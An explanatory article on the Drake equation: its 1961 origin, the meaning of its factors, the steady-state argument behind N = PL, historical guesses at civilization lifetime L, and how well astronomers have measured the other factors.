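# The Drake equation and the lifetime and behaviour of civilizations

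## The Drake equation and the meaning of its seven factors

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilizations in our Galaxy, the Milky Way, astronomers could detect at a given time. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it down in 1961 as a product of seven factors:

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

N is the expected number of detectable civilizations. The product of the first six factors is the number of detectable civilizations that arise in the Galaxy per year. The last factor, L, or longevity, is the average number of years such a civilization stays detectable. Astronomers have spent six decades working on the early factors by counting stars and planets. L is about as poorly known as it was in 1961, because the only civilization anyone has observed is our own, which has not ended.

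### An agenda for a meeting

In the spring of 1960 Frank Drake pointed an 85-foot radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, towards two nearby Sun-like stars and listened for artificial signals. Project Ozma was the first modern search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), and it found nothing. *The Origin of the Drake Equation* (Drake and Sobel, 2010) recounts that in the summer of 1961 J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer at the National Academy of Sciences, telephoned Drake to propose a meeting on the subject. Pearman wanted the guests to discuss the prospects for other societies in the Galaxy and "to attempt an estimate of their number" (statement reproduced in daviddarling.info's *Green Bank Observatory*).

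Drake took on the agenda and started it only a day before the guests arrived, according to his daughter, Nadia Drake (2014), in *How My Dad's Equation Sparked the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. He listed everything one would need to know to judge the chances of a detection, then noticed that multiplying the items together gave the number of detectable civilizations. On 1 November he wrote the equation on a blackboard, and the ten or so participants worked through it factor by factor.

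Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011), in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, treat the middle factors as a chain of conditional probabilities: the chance of life given a habitable planet, then of intelligence given life, then of technology given intelligence. These can be multiplied even if the steps share causes, provided that each fraction refers only to the planets that passed the step before. The factors therefore do not have to be "utterly independent", as Drake thought his topics were.

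According to Drake and Sobel, the participants put in their best guesses and found that the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1 per year, which made N about equal to L. Otto Struve, the observatory's director, ended the meeting with a toast to L: "May it prove to be a very large number."

### The seven factors and their 1961 values

The table gives the ranges that later writers usually attribute to the meeting.

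| Factor | Meaning | 1961 range | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | stars that form in the Galaxy per year, on average | 1 | astronomical |
| $f_p$ | fraction of those stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 | astronomical |
| $n_e$ | planets suitable for life, per star with planets | 1 to 5 | astronomical |
| $f_l$ | fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | 1 | biological |
| $f_i$ | fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | 1 | biological |
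| $f_c$ | fraction of those on which a detectable civilization develops | 0.1 to 0.2 | social |
| $L$ | average years for which it stays detectable | 1,000 to 100,000,000 | social |

The categories in the last column follow Vakoch and Dowd, the editors of a book-length history of the equation, who divide its factors into astronomical, biological and cultural. The boundary between biological and cultural factors falls somewhere near $f_c$. Kellermann (2021), in *20th Century CETI/SETI*, defines $f_c$ as covering both the capability for interstellar communication and an interest in it, and that interest is more cultural than biological.

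Some of the other definitions also involve choices that are easy to miss. Carl Sagan took part in the Green Bank meeting and published an early version of the equation in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963). He took $R_*$ as an average over the Galaxy's whole history, because stars like the Sun live about as long as the Galaxy has existed, so old stars still count. A hundred billion stars over ten billion years gives 10 a year. Sagan also restricted $f_i$ to intelligence with the ability to manipulate objects, which leaves out dolphins, a favourite subject at Green Bank.

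The 1961 values are less reliable than they look in a table. Kellermann knows of no formal record of the meeting, and the SETI Institute's *The Drake Equation* states that the participants wrote down no estimates. The ranges above multiply to a production rate between 0.02 and 0.5 a year, below the "roughly 1" that Drake remembered. Sagan described his discussion as in substantial agreement with the meeting and got 0.1, but he assumed ten times as many stars, and intelligence on a tenth of planets with life instead of all of them. Glade and colleagues use a set of "1961" parameters that multiply to 0.001. The production rates that people trace to 1961 therefore differ by a factor of 1,000, and the usual range for L adds a further factor of 100,000. Multiplying the lowest values in the table gives N = 20, and multiplying the highest gives 50 million.

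People regularly propose an eighth factor. According to the SETI Institute, Drake's usual answer was that the existing seven can account for it. For example, if life or intelligence spreads from star to star, one can raise $f_l$ and $f_c$ to allow for that. The calculation still works, but "fraction" becomes a poor name for these factors, since a factor that also counts colonies can exceed 1.

### Why the number of civilizations is a rate times a lifetime

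Multiplying civilizations per year by years gives a number of civilizations. Explaining why that number should equal the count of civilizations existing at one moment takes a short argument.

Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, borrows the argument from radioactivity. Write P for the production rate, and suppose that every civilization has the same chance, 1/L, of ending or falling silent in any given year. This yearly chance, for a civilization that has lasted so far, is its hazard rate. If N civilizations exist, about N/L of them drop out each year while P new ones appear:

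$$\frac{dN}{dt} = P - \frac{N}{L}$$

In an empty Galaxy there is nothing to lose, so N grows. As it grows the losses grow with it, until they match the arrivals and N stops changing. Setting the left side to zero gives

$$N = P \times L$$

This balance is the steady state. If there are no civilizations at first, the number at time t is $N(t) = PL\,(1 - e^{-t/L})$, which reaches 63% of its final value after a time L and 95% after 3L. *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* (2018) points out that civilizations in this model, unlike animals, do not produce more of their kind, so P stays the same however large N gets.

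The constant hazard rate is assumed only for convenience. *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability* (Balbi, 2017) treats the Drake equation as a case of Little's law, a theorem about queues. Over the long run, the average number of items in a stable system equals the average arrival rate times the average stay. A hospital that admits 10 patients a day for an average of 5 days has 50 patients on an average day, whether the stays are all equal or vary widely.

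If civilizations arise at a rate of 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, and each lasts 10,000 years, then N = 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. Counting gives the same result, because the civilizations present today are those that arose within the last 10,000 years, at one per decade. If L is reduced to 100 years, N falls to 10, even though the stars and planets are the same.

Because L is an average, very different populations of civilizations can give the same N of 1,000. Suppose 99 civilizations in every 100 last a century and the remaining one lasts 990,000 years. The average is still about 10,000 years and N is still about 1,000, but only 10 of the civilizations present at any moment are short-lived and the other 990 are long-lived. A typical detectable civilization can therefore be very different from a typical civilization.

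N is also an average. In *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, Kipping (2021) objects that a fixed N would mean exactly the same number of civilizations at all times, and replaces it with a mean. If births happen at random and independently, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of independent events, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If the mean is 1,000, the number typically fluctuates by about 32 either way, and if the mean is 10, by about 3. Chance alone would cause these fluctuations even if P and L were known exactly, but our uncertainty about P and L matters far more.

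### When the formula fails

All of this assumes a steady state, and Balbi states that neither evidence nor general principle justifies that assumption. How much error the assumption introduces depends mostly on L.

The clearest failure comes when L approaches the age of the Galaxy, about ten billion years. Glade and colleagues proved a more general result that shows why. Let S(u) be the survival function, the probability that a civilization lasts beyond u years, and let t be the time since civilizations could first arise. A civilization born u years ago is still present with probability S(u), and adding up over all possible birth dates gives

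$$N(t) = P \int_0^t S(u)\,du$$

The integral grows towards L as t increases, and reaches it once t exceeds the longest lifetimes. Until then, the Drake formula overcounts. With P = 0.1 and L = 20 billion years, it gives two billion civilizations, although only one billion would ever have arisen. For an L of a hundred million years or less, the error is negligible unless t is also short. Glade and colleagues consider the possibility that events such as gamma-ray bursts, which are enormous stellar explosions, periodically set back life across the Galaxy, in which case t runs only from the last of them.

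A Galaxy can also run out of room. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) works with a finite number of sites and rules out a new birth on a site that already has a civilization. If each empty site produces civilizations at a rate b, then births and deaths balance at

$$N = N_T\,\frac{bL}{1 + bL}$$

where $N_T$ is the number of sites. As long as bL is small this is the ordinary formula, with production rate $N_T b$. When bL is large nearly every site is full, and making L longer still adds almost nothing.

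The production rate may also have changed over time. Panov (2018), in *Dynamical generalizations of the Drake equation*, argues that the formula describes only a stable situation, which may be very far from the truth, and that it should account for both the time life takes to develop and the changing rate of star formation. Changes in star formation seem to matter less. Sagan thought the historical average rate was at least ten times the present one, but Prantzos puts the difference at about a factor of two, and *The Fermi paradox* (2022) describes the Milky Way's history as rather quiet. The time life takes to develop is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows whether the four and a half billion years it took on Earth is fast, slow or normal.

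The Drake equation still works when the rate at which civilizations arise changes over time, provided one uses the recent rate. For civilizations that last 10,000 years, only those that arose in roughly the last 10,000 years affect today's count, and the rate has probably been steady over so short a period. Balbi simulated the effect of using a ten-billion-year average instead. Suppose a million civilizations have arisen within 1,000 light years of Earth over the Galaxy's history. That is an average of one every 10,000 years, so the Drake equation requires an L of about 10,000 years for one of them to be detectable now. In his simulations, the required L ranged from 1,000 years to 100 million years, depending on when most of the civilizations arose. He chose these patterns as illustrations and did not derive them from astrophysics, so the range does not measure the real error, but it shows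 that an average over the Galaxy's history can be a very poor guide to the present rate.

### What N below 1 means

N can be less than 1. If civilizations arise at a rate of one per million years and L is 10,000 years, N is 0.01. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) discusses a hypothesis under which the expected number is mostly far below 1. Our existence does not necessarily rule out such values.

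Prantzos interprets a value of N below 1 as the fraction of time in which the Galaxy has any civilization at all. In his example, a civilization appears every 10 million years and lasts for 2 million. Four civilizations therefore exist for a total of 8 million years in a 40-million-year period, so N = 8/40 = 0.2. *Communicating extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI) interaction models based on the Drake Equation* (2021) uses Little's law to show that the average time between one civilization's appearance and the next is L/N, which is 10 million years in this example. Each civilization in such a Galaxy is alone for its entire existence, though there may be many before and after it.

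Prantzos spaced his civilizations evenly. If they arrive at random, as in Kipping's version, some overlap and the Galaxy is empty more often. The chance that none exists at a given time is $e^{-N}$, so for N = 0.2 at least one exists 18% of the time instead of 20%. The difference is larger at N = 1, where the Galaxy is empty 37% of the time even though it has one civilization on average.

Our own existence does not rule out any of these values, because anyone who asks the question belongs to a civilization and is therefore asking at a time when at least one exists. If civilizations arise independently, the presence of one does not change the expected number of others, which is still N.

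If N is instead large, we have to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why this is so, if they are common, over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. This Fermi question is often called the Fermi paradox. Either a low production rate or a short L would answer it.

### Four durations that go by the name of L

Writers on the subject use "lifetime" for at least four different things, which for humanity differ by orders of magnitude. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years. It has had technology for some thousands of years if cities and metalwork count, but for little more than a century if only radio does. *The Fermi paradox* dates the start of our radio transmissions to about the 1950s, though they began some decades earlier if weak early broadcasts count. Nadia Drake estimates that listeners with equipment like ours could detect us for roughly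 a century, because newer communication technology leaks less power into space.

Since N counts detectable civilizations, L has to be the time for which a civilization "remains detectable", as Drake and Sobel define it. Other definitions are looser. Kellermann's list of the factors gives L as the mean lifetime of a technological civilization. Sagan dated the start of humanity's communicative phase to when it built antennas able to receive interstellar signals, which a civilization could do without ever sending any. Prantzos complains that some authors take L to be a civilization's total lifetime, when for a radio search it is only the length of the radio phase.

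The four do not necessarily nest inside one another in order of decreasing length. Balbi notes that communication can stop long before a species dies out, if it goes radio-quiet, or continue long afterwards, through automatic beacons or large structures that remain visible. Any observable sign of technology, such as a radio signal or the waste heat of industry, is a technosignature, and some technosignatures can persist after the species that made them has died out. Balbi adds that one planet could host several technological species in turn, with dark periods between them.

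A transmission from across the Galaxy that lasted 10,000 years takes 10,000 years to pass Earth, even if it arrives tens of thousands of years after its sender has gone. *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* therefore finds that the number of signals crossing a typical spot in the Galaxy's disk is also N, the number of civilizations transmitting at that moment.

L depends on the searcher's instruments. Frank Drake told his daughter that a civilization with instruments of a different sensitivity "will end up with a different N", even if every other factor is the same. For example, a society might stop leaking radio after a century but survive for another million years. A searcher with only radio telescopes would count just the century toward the average, while one able to detect the society's waste heat might count the whole million years.

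## Published guesses at how long civilizations last

Nobody has measured L, so every value of N depends on a guess at it. The best-known guesses come from a few astronomers who helped found SETI, and they range from about 6,500 years to 10 million years. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how many civilizations survive their early dangers and then last for millions of years.

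### Von Hoerner's list of endings

Sebastian von Hoerner, a German astrophysicist who later worked at Green Bank, published one of the earliest estimates in *Science* in 1961. He attributed much of scientific progress to "the fight for supremacy and the desire for an easy life" (quoted in Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII*). He thought that, if left uncontrolled, the first leads to total destruction and the second to biological or mental degeneration.

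He estimated the average lifetime of a technical civilization by listing the ways one might end, giving each a probability and a typical duration, and taking the weighted average. He put the chance that all life on the planet is destroyed at 5%, after about 100 years, and the chance that only higher life is destroyed at 60%, after about 30 years. He gave degeneration a 15% chance, after about 30,000 years, and loss of interest in technology a 20% chance, after about 10,000 years. He gave unlimited survival a probability of zero.

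$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.60 \times 30 + 0.15 \times 30{,}000 + 0.20 \times 10{,}000 \approx 6{,}500 \text{ years}$$

In von Hoerner's estimate, which is famous for its pessimism about war, destruction ends 65% of civilizations, but these add only 23 years to the average lifetime. Doubling the time before their destruction would add another 23 years. The average is low because he gave unlimited survival a probability of zero. If one civilization in a thousand lasted 100 million years, the average would rise by 100,000 years.

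### Sagan's two outcomes

Carl Sagan rejected that zero and called von Hoerner's estimates very pessimistic in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*. He considered two extreme cases. A civilization might destroy itself within 100 years of becoming able to communicate, or it might learn to live with itself, after which self-destruction becomes unlikely and it lasts more than 100 million years. With Sagan's production rate of 0.1 civilizations a year, N is below 10 if they all destroy themselves within 100 years and above 10 million if they all last more than 100 million years.

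Sagan gave reasons why survivors might last so long. They would control their own heredity, so they would not evolve away from technology. They could cope with geological upheaval, and perhaps with the death of their star. He then supposed that at least a few per cent of civilizations survive that long, set the average lifetime at 10 million years, and got N = 0.1 × 10 million, or one million civilizations.

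Sagan's figures are only roughly consistent. If 3% of civilizations survive and each survivor lasts exactly 100 million years, L is 3 million years. For L to reach 10 million, the survivors would have to last about 330 million years each, but a factor of three matters little here. The weak point is the "few per cent", which Sagan defended only by saying it seemed more reasonable to him than von Hoerner's pessimism. He also assumed that the danger mostly passes after the first century. Survival models can treat such changes in the hazard rate more carefully.

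Sagan also responded to von Hoerner's idea that some civilizations lose interest. He thought a society surrounded by flourishing neighbours would be unlikely to stop communicating, and he credited von Hoerner with the related idea that early messages would teach newcomers how to avoid destroying themselves. In both cases L depends on N, which makes the argument partly circular, because the Galaxy must already contain many long-lived civilizations before they can help others last.

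Von Hoerner and Sagan disagreed about the value of L, but both thought it determined the equation's result. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) lists them and the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii among those who soon concluded that the equation's precision depends mainly on L.

### Grinspoon's immortals

The astrobiologist David Grinspoon took Sagan's long path to its limit. According to Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2017), in *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time*, he proposed that civilizations which overcome their developmental challenges become "immortals", meaning that no threat to their existence limits them any longer. He wrote

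$$L = f_{IC} \times T$$

where $f_{IC}$ is the fraction of civilizations that become immortal and T is the length of time over which this has been happening. If one in a thousand becomes immortal and T is 5 billion years, L is 5 million years.

This L cannot be an average lifetime, because the average would be infinite if even one civilization in a thousand lived forever. The general formula of Glade and colleagues gives this L when the survival function levels off at $f_{IC}$ instead of falling to zero. N is then roughly the number of immortal civilizations that have ever arisen, and it never reaches a steady state because new ones keep arising and none die out.

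Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu object that nobody knows how to find $f_{IC}$ from theory or observation. They also propose a ceiling on L, arguing that a civilization cannot outlast its planet's habitability. A star like the Sun shines steadily for about 10 billion years, so if intelligence takes 4 billion years to evolve, at most 6 billion remain. They allow that a spacefaring civilization might escape this limit by moving outward as its star swells. The ceiling is a physical constraint, but it is 600 times Sagan's value for L, so it does little to narrow the guesses.

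### Drake's 10,000 years

Frank Drake usually gave L as 10,000 years, and he reached that figure in two ways. In a 1988 lecture at Los Alamos, he used von Hoerner's method with his own list of ways a civilization could end. The list included asteroid impacts, but he gave them a negligible probability.

| How detectability ends | Chance | Years detectable | Contribution to L in years |
|---|---|---|---|
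| War destroys the civilization | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Culture declines to subsistence | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Better technology stops leaking signals | 70% | 1,000 | 700 |
| Society abandons technology | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| No limit | 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

The total is about 12,000 years. In Drake's most common ending, the civilization carries on but replaces its broadcasts with cable and optical fibre. As in von Hoerner's list, the common endings hardly affect the average. About 85% of it comes from the one civilization in a thousand that has no limit, and Drake stressed that this was the part he knew least about. Later in the same lecture he supposed that 1% of civilizations become effectively immortal, which raised L to 10 million years. He kept 10,000 years as the more conservative figure for planning searches.

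Drake gave 10,000 years again in 2011, with a different justification, when his daughter interviewed him for the equation's fiftieth anniversary (*The Drake Equation Turns 50*). He supposed that 99% of civilizations are visible for 70 years, while 1% transmit for a billion years out of altruism, to help others find them. The ordinary average of these lifetimes is 10 million years. Drake found it "intuitively offensive" that one outlier with no observational basis should dominate the result, so he proposed using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the lifetimes and gives extreme values much less weight. He said this gives 10,000 years.

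The geometric mean in his own example is about 83 years, not 10,000. To reach 10,000, roughly 30% of civilizations would have to transmit for a billion years. The geometric mean is also the wrong average for the Drake equation. If one civilization arises each year and 1% of them transmit for a billion years, then in the steady state about 10 million altruists are transmitting at any given time, however the lifetimes are summarized. Someone who finds that number absurd has reason to lower the 1% estimate.

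Drake therefore kept the same figure, 10,000 years, for more than two decades while his reason for it changed. This makes the figure look more like a convention than a result. It is reasonable enough for deciding how many stars to search, but it provides no evidence for a calculation of N that uses it.

### A poll in the lecture hall

Drake sometimes asked his lecture audiences to write down their estimates of L and had someone average them. Many people guessed around 100 years, expecting humanity to destroy itself soon. Some guessed around 2,000, which Drake attributed to the length of well-recorded history. A few guessed a billion or more. Drake said nobody ever wrote 10,000, his own estimate.

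His illustration has 100 people, of whom 90 say 100 years, 9 say 2,000 and 1 says a billion:

$$\frac{90 \times 100 + 9 \times 2{,}000 + 1 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100} = 10{,}000{,}270$$

Drake concluded that L may be much larger than we imagine, and that any civilization we detect will probably be far more advanced than ours.

The arithmetic is right, but it averages people's opinions about L, whereas L is an average over civilizations. Drake's conclusion holds only if the share of votes for each lifetime matches the share of civilizations that last that long, so that 90% last a century, 9% last 2,000 years and 1% last a billion years. If one civilization arose each year, the Galaxy would then contain about 270 civilizations of the two shorter-lived kinds and 10 million of the billion-year kind, and almost any signal would come from a very old society, as he said.

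If the votes instead measure how likely each value of L is, there is a 90% chance that the Galaxy contains about 100 civilizations, a 9% chance that it contains 2,000, and a 1% chance that it contains a billion. The expected number is still 10 million, but none of the three possible numbers is close to that, and there is a 99% chance that the number is 2,000 or less.

Treating the votes as frequencies also contradicts every voter. L is already an average, so a person who guesses 100 years is denying that one civilization in a hundred lasts a billion years. If Drake's frequencies were right, the 99 lower guesses would be too small by factors of thousands, and the optimist's guess would be a hundred times too large.

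Some people in the audience were presumably forecasting humanity's own future, which is closer to what Drake needed. But they disagreed mostly about matters that could affect every civilization alike, such as whether any society can live with nuclear weapons for long. If the pessimists are right about that, they are probably right about nearly all civilizations, so there is no reason to expect the optimist's scenario to come true on exactly one planet in a hundred.

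The poll therefore provides no evidence that a small group of very long-lived civilizations exists.

### How far the guesses followed politics

Drake noticed that the share of his audience voting for a short L rose and fell with the political state of the world. He gave no tallies, so this is only an impression, but what the experts wrote shows a similar pattern. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu point out that much of the early speculation about L took place during the Cold War, under the threat of nuclear catastrophe.

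The dangers von Hoerner emphasized changed with the times. In 1961 he worried about war and soft living. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, von Hoerner (1973) put population explosion first in his list of crises, ahead of self-destruction and genetic degeneration. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) argued that even perfect space travel could not solve population growth. Alarm about overpopulation on Earth was widespread in those years. More recent writers have proposed biotechnology, environmental damage and runaway technological change as dangers.

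Estimates of L followed politics less closely than the lists of dangers did. Von Hoerner's 1973 paper assumes an L of 100,000 years, about fifteen times his 1961 average, although he had no new evidence and was now worried about more dangers. He called the value "just a free guess". A rough value was enough because he wanted the distance to the nearest civilization, which varies only with the cube root of L. An error of a factor of 1,000 in L changes that distance by a factor of 10, but it changes N by the full factor of 1,000.

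Sagan is a stronger counterexample. He first presented his estimate to the American Rocket Society on 15 November 1962, less than three weeks after the Cuban missile crisis ended. He acknowledged that L for Earth might be measured in decades, but still settled on an average of 10 million years. He and von Hoerner lived through the same Cold War, yet their estimates differed by a factor of 1,500. Fear of war can raise the estimated share of civilizations that die young, but that share barely affects the average unless almost none survive.

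Political outlook may have had more influence on whether people believed that any civilizations survived. *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (Kaplan, 1971), a Soviet collection first published in Moscow in 1969, contrasts Soviet authors, who linked expansion into space with confidence in the human mind, with Western authors, who saw it as an escape from hardship and conflict. One chapter considers whether short lifetimes could explain the absence of visible alien engineering, but rejects the idea as "monstrous determinism" because it would require practically every civilization to perish early. This rejection was partly a philosophical preference, and the book came from a Soviet state publisher. But the chapter also concedes, more frankly than most, that science could not supply even a rough estimate of how long intelligent societies last.

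Shklovskii changed his mind more than anyone else in the group. In the 1960s he and Sagan wrote a book together, and in a passage quoted on the readers' website Babelio, Sagan describes the two of them as "cautious optimists" who expected between 50,000 and a million civilizations more advanced than ours. At Sagan's production rate, that corresponds to an L between 500,000 and 10 million years. By 1976 Shklovskii was arguing that humanity is probably alone in the Galaxy, because advanced civilizations would expand until their works were visible across space, and astronomers had found no such works. Unlike most guesses at L, his new position was based on an observation. But the absence of visible works can also mean that civilizations rarely arise, so his position did not require a short L.

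### What expert opinion is worth here

Expert guesses are most useful when the experts have seen many similar cases and learned how their earlier guesses turned out. Von Hoerner acknowledged in 1973 that he did not have even one completed example from which to estimate L. An essay published by the National Space Society uses Earth's primates to estimate that families of intelligent creatures last about 3 million years, but it says "we cannot even guess" the lifetimes of civilizations, which are what L requires.

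The guesses are also not independent. Sagan was answering von Hoerner, Shklovskii was Sagan's co-author, and Drake and Sagan had worked through the equation together at Green Bank. Statistical resampling of published estimates can show how widely these people disagree, but it cannot correct an error they all share.

The reasoning behind these guesses is more useful than the numbers, because it shows what we would have to find out. Von Hoerner came close to the central question in a 1979 interview with Gearhart in *FORUM*. He suggested that civilizations might either blow themselves up or stagnate, with little in between, since the rules that keep a society safe might also weed out its curiosity. But he doubted that this could hold without "an exception or two in a billion of cases". Exceptions that lasted 10 billion years would add only 10 years to the average lifetime, L, if they were one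 in a billion, but 10 million years if they were one in a thousand.

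## Which factors are measured and which dominate the uncertainty

How much a poor guess at L matters depends on how well we know the other six factors. Astronomers have measured the first two well and the third roughly. For the other three, Earth is our only example, and the largest uncertainty may be about the origin of life rather than L.

### Stars and planets

The Milky Way turns about two Suns' worth of gas into stars each year. In *The Star Formation Rate of the Milky Way as seen by Herschel*, Elia, Molinari and colleagues (2022) got 2.0 ± 0.7 solar masses by adding up the output of about 35,000 star-forming clumps of gas on infrared maps. They also list earlier estimates made by very different methods, such as counting hot stars and measuring radioactive aluminium, and those since 1982 all lie between 1.1 and 2.6. Newer estimates agree, with 1.5 ± 0.5 in *Gravitational Binding and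 Star Formation in Molecular Clouds of the Milky Way* (2025) and 1 to 3 in *NEFERTITI* (2026). A typical star weighs about half as much as the Sun, so Prantzos converts two solar masses into roughly four stars a year. The values of 1 and 10 used in the early 1960s were not far off.

The fraction of stars with planets, $f_p$, is close to 1. The 1961 estimate of 0.2 to 0.5 was a guess. Wandel (2016), in *How far are Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence after Kepler?*, concluded from planet surveys that most stars probably have planets.

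The number of suitable planets per system, $n_e$, is harder to measure. Astronomers estimate it by counting rocky planets in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet with an atmosphere like Earth's could have liquid water on its surface. NASA designed the Kepler space telescope to count these planets around Sun-like stars. From 2009 to 2013, it monitored more than 150,000 stars for the slight dimming that occurs when a planet transits, or crosses in front of, its star.

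*Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) explains why the mission fell just short of its goal. Most Sun-like stars flicker more than the Sun, which hides small planets. Faults in the electronics also produced false dips that repeated about every 372 days, the telescope's orbital period, so they looked like planets in Earth-like orbits. Four more years of data would have made up for this, but in 2013 the second of the telescope's four pointing wheels failed. The team required three transits for a detection, and 1,420 days of data can only contain three if the planet's year is shorter than 710 days. Planets in the outer part of the habitable zone take longer than that to orbit.

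Every estimate therefore extrapolates from planets that are larger or closer to their stars. Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity*, fitted a curve to planets with orbits under 100 days and extended it to orbits of 363 to 811 days. This gave 8.4 Earth-sized planets in the habitable zone per 100 Sun-like stars. They took sharper images of 198 of Kepler's stars and found that 20% had a companion star too close for Kepler to distinguish. The companion's light makes transits shallower, so Kepler must have missed more small planets than astronomers assumed. Correcting for this raised the figure to between 9.9 and 12.3, depending on how many companions the sharper images missed. A wider definition of the habitable zone gives up to 19.4.

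Other groups have estimated much higher numbers using the same telescope. *Are We There Yet?*, a 2025 review by Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, reports that a NASA study group settled on about 60 per 100 stars in 2017, and that the Kepler team's final analysis gave 37 to 60 for a narrow habitable zone and 58 to 88 for a wide one. Different definitions and star catalogues explain much of the disagreement before 2019, but estimates have barely converged since. With so few detections, adding or removing one candidate planet can change the estimate by a factor of two or three. *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that astronomers have not yet identified a true Earth analog around a Sun-like star.

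The best-funded count in the Drake equation is still uncertain by about a factor of ten, and the factors that follow are much more uncertain.

### From habitable zones to habitats

A planet in the habitable zone is not necessarily habitable, and estimates of how many are habitable span a wider range. They depend heavily on the type of star. About three quarters of stars are red dwarfs, which are small, dim and often prone to flares. Their habitable zones lie so close in that planets there probably keep one side permanently facing the star. Wandel calculated how many habitable planets form in the Galaxy each year. He got 0.004 when he counted only single, Sun-like stars and assumed a low planet fraction, and 4 when he included red dwarfs. Prantzos leaves red dwarfs out and adopts 0.1.

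Scherf, Lammer and Sproß (2024), in *Eta Earth Revisited II*, counted only those rocky planets at the right distance from their star that could also keep an atmosphere of nitrogen and oxygen with little carbon dioxide, which they consider necessary for complex, animal-like life. Their model accounts for where and when the Galaxy's stars formed, excludes regions where supernovae would sterilize planets, and tests whether the star's radiation would strip the atmosphere away. It also allows for oceans, dry land and perhaps a large moon. If carbon dioxide can make up 10% of the air, they estimate a maximum of 250,000 such habitats in the Galaxy, with an uncertainty range for that maximum from 10,000 to 7.4 million. With a limit of 1% carbon dioxide, the maximum is 60,000. If the Galaxy has a hundred billion stars, 250,000 habitats means one per 400,000 stars.

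These figures are upper limits because the model leaves out requirements that nobody can yet quantify. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) nevertheless treats 100,000 to 10 million as a plausible range for the actual number. A species that builds technology may need more than an animal does. *How common are biological ETIs in the Galaxy?* (Scherf and Lammer, 2025) adds dry land, some form of tectonics and enough oxygen for fire to the requirements.

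The high and low counts differ by five orders of magnitude mostly because some people include biological requirements in $n_e$ and others don't, not because the astronomy is that uncertain. If a suitable planet only has to be rocky and have the right temperature, the question of whether animals could breathe there is left to $f_l$ and $f_i$. If $n_e$ includes that question, the biological factors become correspondingly larger. N is the same either way, but the uncertainty appears in a different factor. I'll use the first, simpler definition of $n_e$ from here on.

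### The origin of life and of intelligence

Earth is the only planet known to have life, and life began there early. Wandel puts the start at 3.5 to 3.8 billion years ago, perhaps only 100 million years after asteroids stopped bombarding the surface. Many people take this as a sign that life starts easily. Rahvar and Rouhani, for example, conclude that "life forms rapidly on habitable planets" and set the probability to 1.

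We could not have observed a late start to life on Earth. Rahvar and Rouhani put Earth's remaining habitable time at about 1.3 billion years. If intelligence always takes about as long to evolve as it did here, life had to begin within roughly the first 1.4 billion years for observers to exist. Suppose life starts on only one suitable planet in a trillion. On the few planets that later produce observers, the starting dates will be spread evenly over those 1.4 billion years, so about 7% of observers will find that life began in the first 100 million. If life always starts immediately, all observers will find this. The early start therefore favours, by at most about 14 to 1, the view that life starts easily over the view that it almost never starts. If life on Earth actually took 500 million years to start, the ratio is below 4 to 1.

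Life's early start on Earth is some evidence that life begins easily, but not if the right chemistry exists only on young planets, since life would then start early or never. The early start also doesn't show how improbable life might be if it does not begin easily. On the usual view, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, the fact that Earth has life is even less help, because everyone who asks how likely life is lives on a planet where it began.

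How often intelligence evolves is no better understood. On Earth it took most of the planet's habitable lifetime to appear, which is consistent with intelligence usually taking much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Rahvar and Rouhani argue that evolution tends towards complexity, so an industrial species will eventually appear. But they also estimate that about a billion species have lived on Earth, and only one has built radio telescopes. Wandel considers any probability from very small to nearly 1 possible. Prantzos combines life, intelligence and technology into one factor and points out that it has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit above zero.

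### What it means for L to dominate

Drake and Sagan thought L decided the value of N because they had already fixed values for most of the other factors. Under the usual 1961 values, life and intelligence are certain to arise on every suitable planet, so L is the only large unknown. Someone who doubts that life starts easily has no reason to accept this conclusion.

Prantzos also calls L, a civilization's lifetime, the most important factor, because it limits how far the civilization's influence can spread and so whether it ever meets another. His argument is about contact, so the biological factors could still be less certain than L.

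The Drake equation multiplies its factors, so making any one of them ten times larger makes N ten times larger. A factor therefore dominates the uncertainty in N only if it is more uncertain than the others.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) compared the factors in this way in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and concluded that the origin of life is far more uncertain than L. They objected to using a single best guess for each factor, because this treats the guesses as certain.

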